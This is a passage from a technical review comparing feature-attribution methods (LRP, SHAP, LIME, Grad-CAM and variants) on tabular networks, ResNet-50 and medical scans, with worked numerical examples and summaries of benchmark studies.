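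The early evidence for LRP on tables comes from Ullah, Rios and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Structured Data using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They trained one-dimensional convolutional networks on two public datasets. These networks slide small filters along each row and so combine neighbouring columns, even though column order is usually arbitrary. One dataset describes 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom left the company, in 19 columns that became 28 after the categories were split into separate columns. The other has 30 columns and about 285,000 card transactions, of which only 492 are fraudulent.

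Ullah and colleagues ranked the columns by their scores across all correctly predicted positive cases. For customers who left, they report that all three methods shared five of LRP's top eight columns, including the monthly contract and high monthly charges. Their ranking table shows slightly less agreement, with five columns shared by LRP and SHAP and four by all three methods. On the fraud data, LIME and SHAP had the same top eight columns. LRP's top eight included only five of these, though that is still well above the two or so expected by chance.

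Explaining one record on a laptop took 1 to 2 seconds with LRP, 22 with LIME and 108 with SHAP. *XPlainIT*, by Mckeever, Ullah and Rios, reports about 60 seconds for SHAP in a demonstration of the same system. One pass through such a small network should take milliseconds at most, so setup and drawing the heat map probably account for most of LRP's time. The order of the three methods is credible, but the ratios are a poor guide to other systems.

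As a check, Ullah and colleagues retrained their network on the 16 columns that LRP ranked highest, and accuracy on the telephone data rose from 82.6% to 85.5%. This is weak evidence of faithfulness. Ullah and colleagues appear to have chosen the columns using test records, their best new network had an extra convolutional layer, and they did not retrain on the top columns from LIME or SHAP. The accuracy of logistic regression barely changed, from 79.9% to 80.0%. The test also measures whether the columns are useful to a new model rather than whether the old model relied on them.

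### Later tests

Koenen and Wright ran a more informative test on simulated tables where the true effect of every column is known. In one set of simulations, 12 columns each had a separate effect on the outcome. They trained ordinary networks on the data, repeated this 200 times per setting, and measured how closely each method's scores followed the true effects across 1,000 test rows.

LRP's basic rule did almost as well as DeepSHAP when effects were linear and columns were centred on zero. It became much worse and less stable with non-linear effects, and uncentred columns added to the problem. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and single-reference methods that used the column averages did well throughout.

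LRP can miss a stepped effect. Suppose a network adds one point once a column is above 2, by computing ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2). For a value of 5, this gives 4 − 3 = 1. A small increase in the value would not change the output, so the gradient is zero. LRP therefore gives the column a score of 0 and assigns the point to the biases. DeepLIFT with a reference value of 0 gives the column the full point.

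In a second experiment, only 10 of the 20 columns had any effect, and the methods had to identify them. Among the methods that divide a prediction among the columns, DeepSHAP and its relatives were the most reliable, and LRP was generally worse. Koenen and Wright's tables had no correlated columns and no interactions. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP depart from exact Shapley values when columns interact, so the simulations probably overstate how well these two methods perform.

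Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, tested LRP on much wider tables. They trained networks to predict the survival of 6,248 patients with 15 types of cancer from the activity of 2,000 genes. They then took the 100 genes that each of six methods scored highest and checked how many were individually related to survival, how many appeared in cancer databases, and how much the list changed when they retrained the network. DeepSHAP came first overall and LRP fifth, ahead only of a method that shuffles one column at a time. LRP's list had about a third fewer survival-related genes than DeepSHAP's, but more genes that appeared in the databases than any other method's list.

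None of these three criteria measures faithfulness. A well-known gene may play no part in a particular network's prediction, so agreement with the databases is closer to a measure of plausibility. Zuo and colleagues also used the version of LRP that leaves biases out of the denominator and can reverse signs, so their ranking may partly reflect that choice.

Many comparisons on tables still omit LRP. *Explainability in action*, a benchmark on four healthcare tables, covers SHAP, LIME and three other methods but not LRP.

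### 137,778 predictions from clinical records

Fan and colleagues' reproducibility study is the clearest recent case where sampling is too slow. They used three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes from hospital records. Because SHAP and LIME were slow, they compared all the methods on only about 1,000 records per task. They estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, or about 7.8 and 1.7 seconds per prediction.

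To measure faithfulness, they removed the features that a method ranked as relevant, which should lower the predicted probability, and then those it ranked as irrelevant, which should not. They combined the two results into one score and counted how many of the nine network-task pairs each method won. One method works only on networks with attention layers, so it could compete on only six pairs.

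| | Beat SHAP | Beat LIME | Beat random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SHAP | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| LIME | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and the attention method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Both were faster than the sampling methods and usually more faithful by this measure.

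Fan and colleagues did not test LRP, so this result does not count as a win for it. DeepLIFT, the most similar method in the study, lost to SHAP in six of nine cases and to random scores in three. The three losses to random scores all came from networks with attention layers, so they are weaker evidence about an ordinary network on a table. The study also left out DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, but its result for Integrated Gradients is encouraging for GradientSHAP, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference rows.

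LIME used only 200 samples per explanation, compared with its default of 5,000. This made it faster and may partly explain its poor faithfulness. If the time grows in proportion to the number of samples, the default setting would take about 1,600 hours instead of 64.

Fan and colleagues recommend against SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models. That seems right for explaining predictions for every patient in a hospital database. But a doctor with a question about one patient can easily wait eight seconds, and SHAP beat random scores in every case.

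For an ordinary network on a table, DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP with about 100 background rows is a better default than LRP. Both allow the user to choose the comparison, need little extra computation, and did better in the simulations. A team can then run a sampling method on a few dozen rows to check whether interactions make the fast scores inaccurate. LRP is a reasonable choice when zero is a natural reference value for every column and the effects are close to linear.

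### Grad-CAM needs a map

Grad-CAM is the only one of the four methods that doesn't work on an ordinary network for tables. It needs a feature map, a grid of activations in which each cell corresponds to a place in the input. In the invented network, unit A combines all three columns and unit B combines two, so neither corresponds to a place in the row. Their order is also arbitrary, since swapping them would not change any prediction. A heat map over these units would not show the bank which columns mattered.

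Treating the row itself as the map doesn't help, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all cells of a map. That makes sense for an image, where a filter detects the same pattern everywhere. The borrower's three gradients are 7, 5 and −3, which average 3. Multiplying that average by the values gives late payments 6, the balance 3 and years in the job 9, so years in the job would appear to raise the risk most, although it lowers it.

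Some practitioners turn each row into a small image so they can use a convolutional network. They assign each column to a pixel, often placing correlated columns close together, and the column's value sets the pixel's brightness. Grad-CAM then runs without errors, but its map has a different meaning from one for a photograph.

If 500 columns are spread over an image of 28 by 28 pixels and the network's last feature map has 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers about ten columns. A bright cell means something in that group, or in pixels nearby, raised the score, but it doesn't identify which column. Because Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, it also can't show evidence against the class.

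The groups also depend on the layout. An analyst or a layout algorithm decides which columns are neighbours in a converted table, whereas the camera determines which pixels are neighbours in a photograph. A different layout would group the columns differently and require a newly trained network. If correlated columns are neighbours, a bright cell may at least point to a meaningful group, such as several measures of debt, but if the layout is arbitrary, a bright top left corner is close to meaningless.

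LRP and SHAP avoid this loss of detail on the same converted table because they can score individual pixels, so a column that has a pixel to itself gets its own score. Grad-CAM would have a similar problem with the one-dimensional networks of Ullah and colleagues. It could produce a result, because their feature maps run along the row, but each position would blend a column with those that happen to be next to it in the table.

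## A convolutional network on photographs and scans: Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM suits photographs and scans because a convolutional network's feature maps keep the image's layout. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. It averages each map to one number, and a single final layer combines the 2,048 averages into a score for each class.

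Grad-CAM explains a class score with a map of 49 cells and needs almost no setup on this network. LRP scores all 50,176 pixels and can show evidence against a class, but its scores depend heavily on the rule the user picks for each layer.

### Grad-CAM on two small feature maps

Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight, then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

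Here y is the class score before the network converts it to a probability, A^k_ij is the activation of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in a map. The weight α_k is the average gradient of y over the map's cells.

Take an invented network with two maps of 2 by 2 cells, one responding to fur and the other to feathers. Its final layer has a separate weight for every cell and ignores the bottom row entirely. For the class "cat", the numbers are:

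| Cell | Fur: activation | Fur: gradient | Feathers: activation | Feathers: gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Top right | 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The average gradient is 2 for fur and −1 for feathers, so each cell's weighted sum is twice its fur activation minus its feather activation. The ReLU then replaces the −2 in the top right with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because they wanted the map to show only evidence for the class, and they found that maps without it localized objects less well.

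### A map of 49 cells

On ResNet-50, each cell of the Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually enlarges the map by interpolation and lays it over the photograph, which makes it look far more detailed than it is. A smooth outline around a cat's ear comes from the interpolation, since the whole ear may fit in one cell.

The squares are also approximate. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after dozens of layers a cell's activation can depend on pixels far outside its square.

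Grad-CAM can use an earlier layer with more cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps then distinguish classes much less well. LayerCAM, a later variant, weights each location by its own positive gradient and combines maps from several layers. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that higher resolution can amplify noise or show the wrong evidence in greater detail.

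### What averaging the gradients discards

In the invented network, Grad-CAM gives the bottom right cell a score of 3, although nothing in that cell can change the prediction. The cell's gradients are zero, but Grad-CAM replaces them with averages that include the top row.

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

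$$H_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

This gives 10 for the top left, −4 for the top right and zero for the bottom row. The values add up to 6, which is the class score if the final layer has no bias. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM splits the score exactly in this way, apart from the bias, for any network with one fully connected layer after its last feature maps.

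ResNet-50 is a special case in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. The network averages each feature map before its final layer, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging those gradients. Before the ReLU, the 49 values in this map add up to the class score minus the bias, so a user who wants to see evidence against the class can leave out the ReLU.

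The difference matters for networks without this averaging step and for earlier layers. HiResCAM runs on VGG-16, an older network, but the proof does not apply because VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its feature maps.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 from which they had removed the averaging step. They showed 250 pairs of ResNet maps to online workers, and five workers judged each pair. For most classes, the workers found Grad-CAM's maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. For dogs, workers chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%.

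Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines on the ResNet (31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM), probably because spreading a map outwards covers more of the object. Grad-CAM was still the less faithful method, since only HiResCAM reproduced the network's calculation.

### Highlighting a region the network cannot use

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested the averaging problem on a trained network, a VGG-16 modified so that its first fully connected layer ignored the lower 9 of the 14 rows in every final feature map. Cells in the upper rows also depend on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% without the modification.

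They then made 100 images by joining parts of two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one animal in the visible part and the other in the blind strip. They made another 100 with an image generator, showing one animal stacked on top of another. Grad-CAM highlighted part of the blind strip in both sets.

On the joined photographs, the strip had on average 22.7% of the map's total intensity, measured as the square root of the summed squares. By the same measure, a uniform map would have 49% there. Grad-CAM's maps therefore favoured the visible area, but someone looking at one map could not tell which highlights were false.

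HiResCAM gave the strip no intensity, but its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, including a large area that the network could use. Pixels in that area affected the prediction through cells further up, and HiResCAM showed their influence at the positions of those cells. Even an exact division of the score among cells can therefore be misleading about which pixels mattered.

The experiment provides little evidence about Grad-CAM on a standard ResNet-50, where every cell of the last feature maps contributes to the average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNets to future work.

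### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and the price of avoiding gradients

Many variants keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum and change only the weights. Grad-CAM++ uses positive gradients and gives some locations more influence than others, which helps when an image contains several objects of the same class. In the invented network, it would give the feather map a weight of zero, so the top right cell would count as evidence for a cat despite its feathers.

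Score-CAM avoids gradients altogether:

1. Enlarge one feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to values between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens everything outside the areas where the map is active.
3. Run the network on the masked image and use the class score to set the map's weight.
4. Repeat for every feature map and add up the weighted maps.

This takes 2,048 model calls for ResNet-50's last layer. If each call takes 10 milliseconds, one explanation takes about 20 seconds, compared with roughly 10 milliseconds for Grad-CAM.

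Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls. This also takes 2,048 steps, but each step only has to repeat the layers after the feature maps, which on ResNet-50 are average pooling and the final layer. A version that reuses the earlier results is therefore fast.

The next table combines the costs with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results on the joined photographs:

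| Method | How it weights the maps | Work on ResNet-50's last layer | Intensity in the blind strip (masked VGG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | One call, short backward pass | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, weighted by location | One call, short backward pass | 28.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | One call, short backward pass | 0% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the map | One call, 2,048 repeats of the final layers | 21.0% |
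| Score-CAM | Score on the masked image | About 2,048 calls | 19.9% |

Score-CAM required extra computation but hardly reduced the false highlights. They come from giving each feature map one weight for the whole image, which Score-CAM still does.

Newer methods call the model fewer times than Score-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues report that ReciproCAM, which changes feature maps one location at a time, is 148 times faster than Score-CAM. gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most important maps and runs Score-CAM only on those, which made it about eight times faster on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Eshghi and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM-style methods as the first diagnostic tool because they are the fastest and most convenient.

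### Why LRP needs several rules

LRP's basic rule, which divides each unit's relevance in proportion to its inputs' contributions, works poorly when applied to every layer of a deep image network. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) found that it produced noisy maps on VGG-16, and that the maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture hardly differed.

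The noise comes from contributions that nearly cancel. In the credit-risk network, the contributions to unit A were 4, 1 and −3, so LRP divided the unit's 6 points of relevance into 12, 3 and −9. The absolute values of these scores add up to 24, four times the original 6. If this happened at each of ten layers, the total of the absolute values could grow by a factor of about a million, while the signed scores would still add up to 6.

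The *gamma rule* reduces this growth by giving positive weights extra influence. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives it in this form, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma\,w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik}+\gamma\,w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

The term w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For unit A, a larger γ gives smaller and less contradictory scores:

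| | Basic rule (γ = 0) | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | Positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 12 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Card balance | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Years in job | −9 | −5.5 | −2.6 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| Sum ignoring signs | 24 | 17.1 | 11.1 | 6 |

The last column shows the limit as γ becomes very large, known as the *z⁺ rule*. The related *alpha-beta rule* distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, while α = 2 and β = 1 assigns 9.6, 2.4 and −6 to unit A's inputs.

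For ResNet-50, a reasonable combination is:

- **Final layer:** the epsilon rule with a small ε, which stays close to the network's own calculation and keeps the classes apart.
- **Convolutional layers:** the gamma rule, which limits the noise.
- **Pixels:** a *bounded rule*, which compares each pixel with the darkest or brightest possible value, so that a black pixel can receive relevance too. For example, a value of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 contributes 1 if its weight is −1.

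Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used a similar combination in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. On VGG-16, they lowered γ from 1.0 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers and used the basic rule for the fully connected layers.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested an older combination, with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object. Combined rules localized objects better and separated classes more clearly than one rule used throughout the network. They had first found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did. That finding makes localization a better proxy for faithfulness here than it usually is, but it holds only on average, and some predictions may still rely on the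 background.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) tested how well VGG networks classified images from only their most relevant pixels. With the 25% of pixels that the epsilon rule scored highest, accuracy was about 2.5%, the lowest among the LRP versions compared.

### Normalization layers and shortcuts

ResNet-50 has two further components that LRP software must handle: normalization layers and shortcuts.

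A normalization layer follows each convolution. It subtracts a stored average, divides by a stored measure of spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. These numbers are fixed after training, so software can merge the layer into the convolution's weights and bias before running LRP.

Suppose two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a convolution's sum of 6, and the normalization layer subtracts 5 and doubles the result, giving 2. Merging the two layers makes the contributions 8 and 4, with a bias of −10. If the unit's relevance is 2, the basic rule gives the inputs 8 and 4 and the bias −10. Software that passed the relevance through the normalization layer unchanged would give the inputs 1.33 and 0.67.

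Merging also affects the gamma rule, because a negative scale in the normalization layer reverses the sign of every weight in the convolution. Without merging, the rule would favour the wrong inputs.

ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. LRP can divide the relevance between these two terms in proportion to their values. If the shortcut contributes 3 and the block contributes 1, the shortcut gets three quarters of the relevance.

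*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023) notes that LRP is more complicated to implement when different layers use different rules. Some libraries reduce this work by providing ready-made combinations, such as EpsilonPlusFlat, which the tutorial for the Python library Zennit uses. The "plus" refers to the z⁺ rule, which has a serious weakness, in the convolutional layers.

### The charge that LRP ignores the last layers

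Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argue in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) that several popular propagation rules produce almost the same map whichever class the user asks about. The z⁺ rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, and repeatedly mixing them erases the differences between starting classes.

Suppose each layer has a left and a right unit. The left unit passes 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right, while the right unit passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. An explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left and one for "dog" with all of it on the right:

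| Layers passed | Relevance on the left, "cat" | Relevance on the left, "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an explanation passed through a long chain of non-negative layers always ends up barely depending on its starting point.

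Negative shares can prevent the loss. If the left unit passed on shares of 2 and −1 and the right unit −1 and 2, the difference between "cat" and "dog" would triple at every layer. But this growth also amplifies noise, so choosing γ is a trade-off between noisy maps and maps that don't depend on the class.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 ImageNet photographs. On VGG-16, they compared each map for the correct class with a map for a random class. The similarity was very close to 1 (identical) for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. When they started the backward pass from random numbers instead of a class score, the z⁺ rule still produced nearly the same relevance pattern each time. The problem persisted with α = 2, β = 1, the most common setting that keeps negative evidence.

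Combined rules helped only partly. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers could change how strongly the relevance map highlighted each area, but not the details within it. On ResNet-50, Sixt and colleagues found that the problem remained across the whole image. The network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutions work on such small feature maps that a few of them are enough to mix information from every cell.

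Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, replied to a related test. It randomizes a network's upper layers and counts a method as better the more its maps change. They make two objections:

- Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps have little in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods.
- Maps should stay partly the same. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever happens above. In ResNet-34, shortcuts also preserve much of the output, and class scores before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated.

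They also covered image regions with blurred patches in order of relevance. By this measure, several LRP versions were clearly more faithful than three gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

The objections are convincing reasons not to rank methods by randomization, but they don't explain why the maps for two classes are nearly the same in an unchanged network. The covering test can also mislead, because most ImageNet photographs show a single object and a method that outlines that object for every class can do well. Guided backpropagation, which largely ignores the upper layers, also did well on this test.

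The dispute continues in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), which argues that earlier theories can describe known odd behaviors, such as nearly identical maps after randomization, but cannot predict new ones. It proposes that the maps represent the information the network used rather than scores for its inputs. This may explain why the maps look convincing, but someone who wants to know what counted towards "cat" rather than "dog" still needs scores that depend on the class.

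Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and their proof does not cover it because the rule keeps some negative shares. With a large γ, however, it is close to the z⁺ rule. Users can check their settings by making a map for each class in an image that contains two. If the maps are almost the same, γ is probably too large.

### Choosing between the two on ResNet-50

| | Grad-CAM | LRP with combined rules |
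|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 49 cells | 50,176 pixels |
| Evidence against the class | Removed by the ReLU; available without it | Included, unless the rules pass on only positive shares |
| Setup | Choose a layer | Choose rules, merge normalization layers, handle shortcuts |
| Passes | One forward, a very short backward | One forward, one full backward |
| Time for 10,000 images | About 100 s | About 5 min |
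| Main risk | Coarse maps that look precise | Noise, or nearly the same map for every class |

The times assume 10 milliseconds for a forward pass and 20 for a full backward pass, without batching. The gamma rule needs extra arithmetic, so LRP may take longer than this. Both methods are fast enough for most uses, so resolution and setup matter more than running time.

Grad-CAM is the better starting point on ResNet-50 because it is hard to set up wrongly and its map exactly describes the last step of the calculation. LRP is worth the extra work when the evidence is smaller than a cell of Grad-CAM's map, such as a thin crack in a machine part, or when the user needs to know which pixels counted against a class.

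Users can also explain the difference between two class scores, for example to find out why the network chose one breed of dog over a similar one. Finer-CAM does this with Grad-CAM and related methods, and Eshghi and colleagues report that it improved localization on photographs of birds and cars.

Relevance-CAM combines the two approaches by using LRP instead of gradients to weight the feature maps. Eshghi and colleagues report that it was more faithful than Grad-CAM in ResNet-50's earlier layers, where the maps have more cells but the gradients are less reliable.

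### Scans and radiologists' outlines

Medical studies often judge these maps by comparing them with a doctor's markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and that benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect from a coarse map.

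*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a more recent review of 75 medical and industrial studies, reaches a similar conclusion about resolution. It describes Grad-CAM and LRP as efficient enough for near real-time use but sometimes coarse in complex regions, and SHAP and LIME as more detailed but more computationally demanding. Calling LRP coarse is surprising because it scores single pixels, although some of its rules are designed to spread relevance over wider areas.

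The chest X-ray study measured localization, so a poor score does not prove that a map is unfaithful. Draelos and Carin cite a network that detected pneumonia partly from metal tokens in the X-ray. A faithful map for that network would highlight the tokens and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the lung.

They also show the opposite danger on CT scans, where a doctor who relied on Grad-CAM might have rejected a sound model. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which suggested that the network had used the wrong organs. HiResCAM, applied to the same network and scans, highlighted the lungs. Because the network ended in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM's map matched the network's calculation.

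## The same images explained by LIME and SHAP through image segments

LIME and KernelSHAP can explain ResNet-50 without access to its feature maps. The obstacle is the number of features, since a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. KernelSHAP's default setting would draw 102,400 coalitions, about two per pixel, and evaluating them would take 17 minutes at 10 milliseconds per model call. At 100 coalitions per pixel, one explanation would take almost 14 hours. Most of those calls would also provide little information, because changing a single pixel rarely changes the prediction.

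Both methods therefore score segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that they show or hide as a whole. This keeps the computation manageable, but the scores depend on where the segment borders are and on what fills the hidden areas.

### LIME with 50 segments and 1,000 masked copies

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe LIME's default procedure for images:

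1. Divide the image into segments with the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels that are close in both colour and position.
2. Make a copy of the image and toss a coin for every segment. Depending on the result, keep the segment or paint it in its own mean colour.
3. Give the copy the weight exp(−(1 − √k)²/2ν²), where k is the share of segments still visible and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default.

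After making all the copies, LIME calls the model on each one and fits a weighted ridge regression, as it does for tables.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses LIME with 50 segments and 1,000 perturbed copies of each image. At 10 milliseconds per call, the 1,000 calls take 10 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as Grad-CAM. The average segment has about 1,000 pixels, roughly the size of one of the 49 cells in Grad-CAM's map for ResNet-50. LIME's extra calls therefore don't give it finer resolution, although its segments follow the edges in the picture.

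The copies also hide 25 of the 50 segments on average, and nearly all of them hide between 14 and 36. LIME's scores therefore mostly describe how the network behaves when half the picture is missing. The weights only partly correct for this, since a copy with 20 hidden segments has a weight of 0.67 and one with 30 has 0.34.

KernelSHAP can use the same segments. The Python library DIANNA runs it on segments from the SLIC algorithm. With 50 segments and one filling for the hidden segments, evaluating KernelSHAP's default of 2,148 coalitions takes 21 seconds. KernelSHAP uses the prediction for a completely hidden image instead of the average prediction.

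### How many copies are enough

As with tables, LIME's scores settle at fixed values with enough samples. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for d segments, the number of copies that guarantees a total error below ε grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of segments multiplies the guarantee by at least 128, and a narrower kernel raises it even faster.

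The formula is useless for choosing a sample size. With its constants included, it gives about 10^49 copies for 50 segments and the default kernel width, if the total error in a probability model's scores is to stay below 0.1 with 95% certainty. This number is an upper limit from a proof, and Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the limit is poor when there are many segments or the kernel is narrow.

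The same regression formula as for tables gives a more realistic estimate. If the linear model's errors in predicting the network's output have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points with 1,000 copies. Dividing the image into 200 segments raises the standard error only slightly, but smaller segments usually have smaller effects, so more of them are hard to distinguish from noise.

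### Objects split over several segments

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out LIME's scores for a simple detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is completely visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment scores 1 and all others score 0. If it is spread over p segments and the kernel is wide, each of them scores about 1/2^(p−1). Shapley values would divide the credit equally:

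| Segments containing part of the shape | LIME score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 |

When the shape spans eight segments, only about four of LIME's 1,000 copies show all of it, so the regression has almost no examples of the whole shape to fit. The table is the same for a detector that needs only one of the p parts, because hiding a single segment then rarely changes the output. An object can therefore determine the prediction and still get low LIME scores in every segment. The halving occurs even if only a few pixels of the shape fall in a second segment.

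Segments can also be too large. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels fills a tenth of an average segment, but the whole segment gets a single score, so a doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to the lesion or to the tissue around it.

Finding a good segment size takes some trial and error. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, a bachelor's thesis (Keak, 2026), compares three segment counts on a photo of a golden retriever. With 30 segments, some covered both the dog and the road behind it. With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth were separate, and with 200 the segments were too small to interpret.

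The explanation also depends on the segmentation algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) reports that the alternatives to quickshift marked fewer irrelevant areas in images of plants. The best of them makes small, even segments, which would probably suit large, irregular features less well. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), automatic segmentation fails on noisy images, stripes such as a zebra's, partly covered objects and many medical images. The paper proposes letting users draw the segments by hand.

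### How the filling changes the scores

For a model that is linear in the pixels, LIME gives each segment the sum of the model's pixel weights times the difference between the original pixels and the filling. KernelSHAP gives the same result. Suppose a model scores a skin lesion by how dark one segment is, as 255 minus its average brightness. The lesion fills the segment and has a brightness of 60, while the skin around it has 180:

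| Filling | Brightness of the filling | Score of the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −60 |
| Segment's own mean colour | 60 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 128 | +68 |
| Colour of the surrounding skin | 180 | +120 |

The lesion can count for the diagnosis, against it or not at all, depending on what replaces it in the image. A blur mixes the lesion with the skin, so the lesion's score would fall between 0 and 120. LIME's default does badly here because the segmentation is good. When a segment fits the lesion exactly, LIME repaints it in the lesion's own colour.

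Real networks have the same problem. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight fixed fillings on a photo that a network had classified as "band-aid", including black, the segment's mean colour and the colours of neighbouring segments. The band-aid did not rank as the most important segment with any of them. Lindl and colleagues explain that such failures can occur because the filling resembles what it replaces or because the outline of the painted area reveals the object.

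Masked images are also unlike anything in the network's training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to what was still visible, and LIME typically hides half of the image.

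When LIME explained ResNet-50's predictions using eight different filling colours, the top features for any two colours agreed hardly more than random picks would. In a test that removed the top features, random explanations changed the predictions about as quickly as LIME's. Retraining the network on partly masked images reduced the bias from masking, but the retrained network is a different model from the one that needed explaining.

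This bias can be dangerous on medical scans. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a classifier that shifted towards "healthy" when unimportant regions were masked, even though the tumour was still visible. LIME would then count those regions as evidence for a tumour.

### Painting in a plausible background

Inpainting fills the removed part of an image with plausible content. The SHAP library offers two classical inpainting algorithms, as well as blurring and fixed values. Agarwal and Nguyen used a generative network called DeepFill, and Lindl and colleagues replaced it with a newer one, LaMa.

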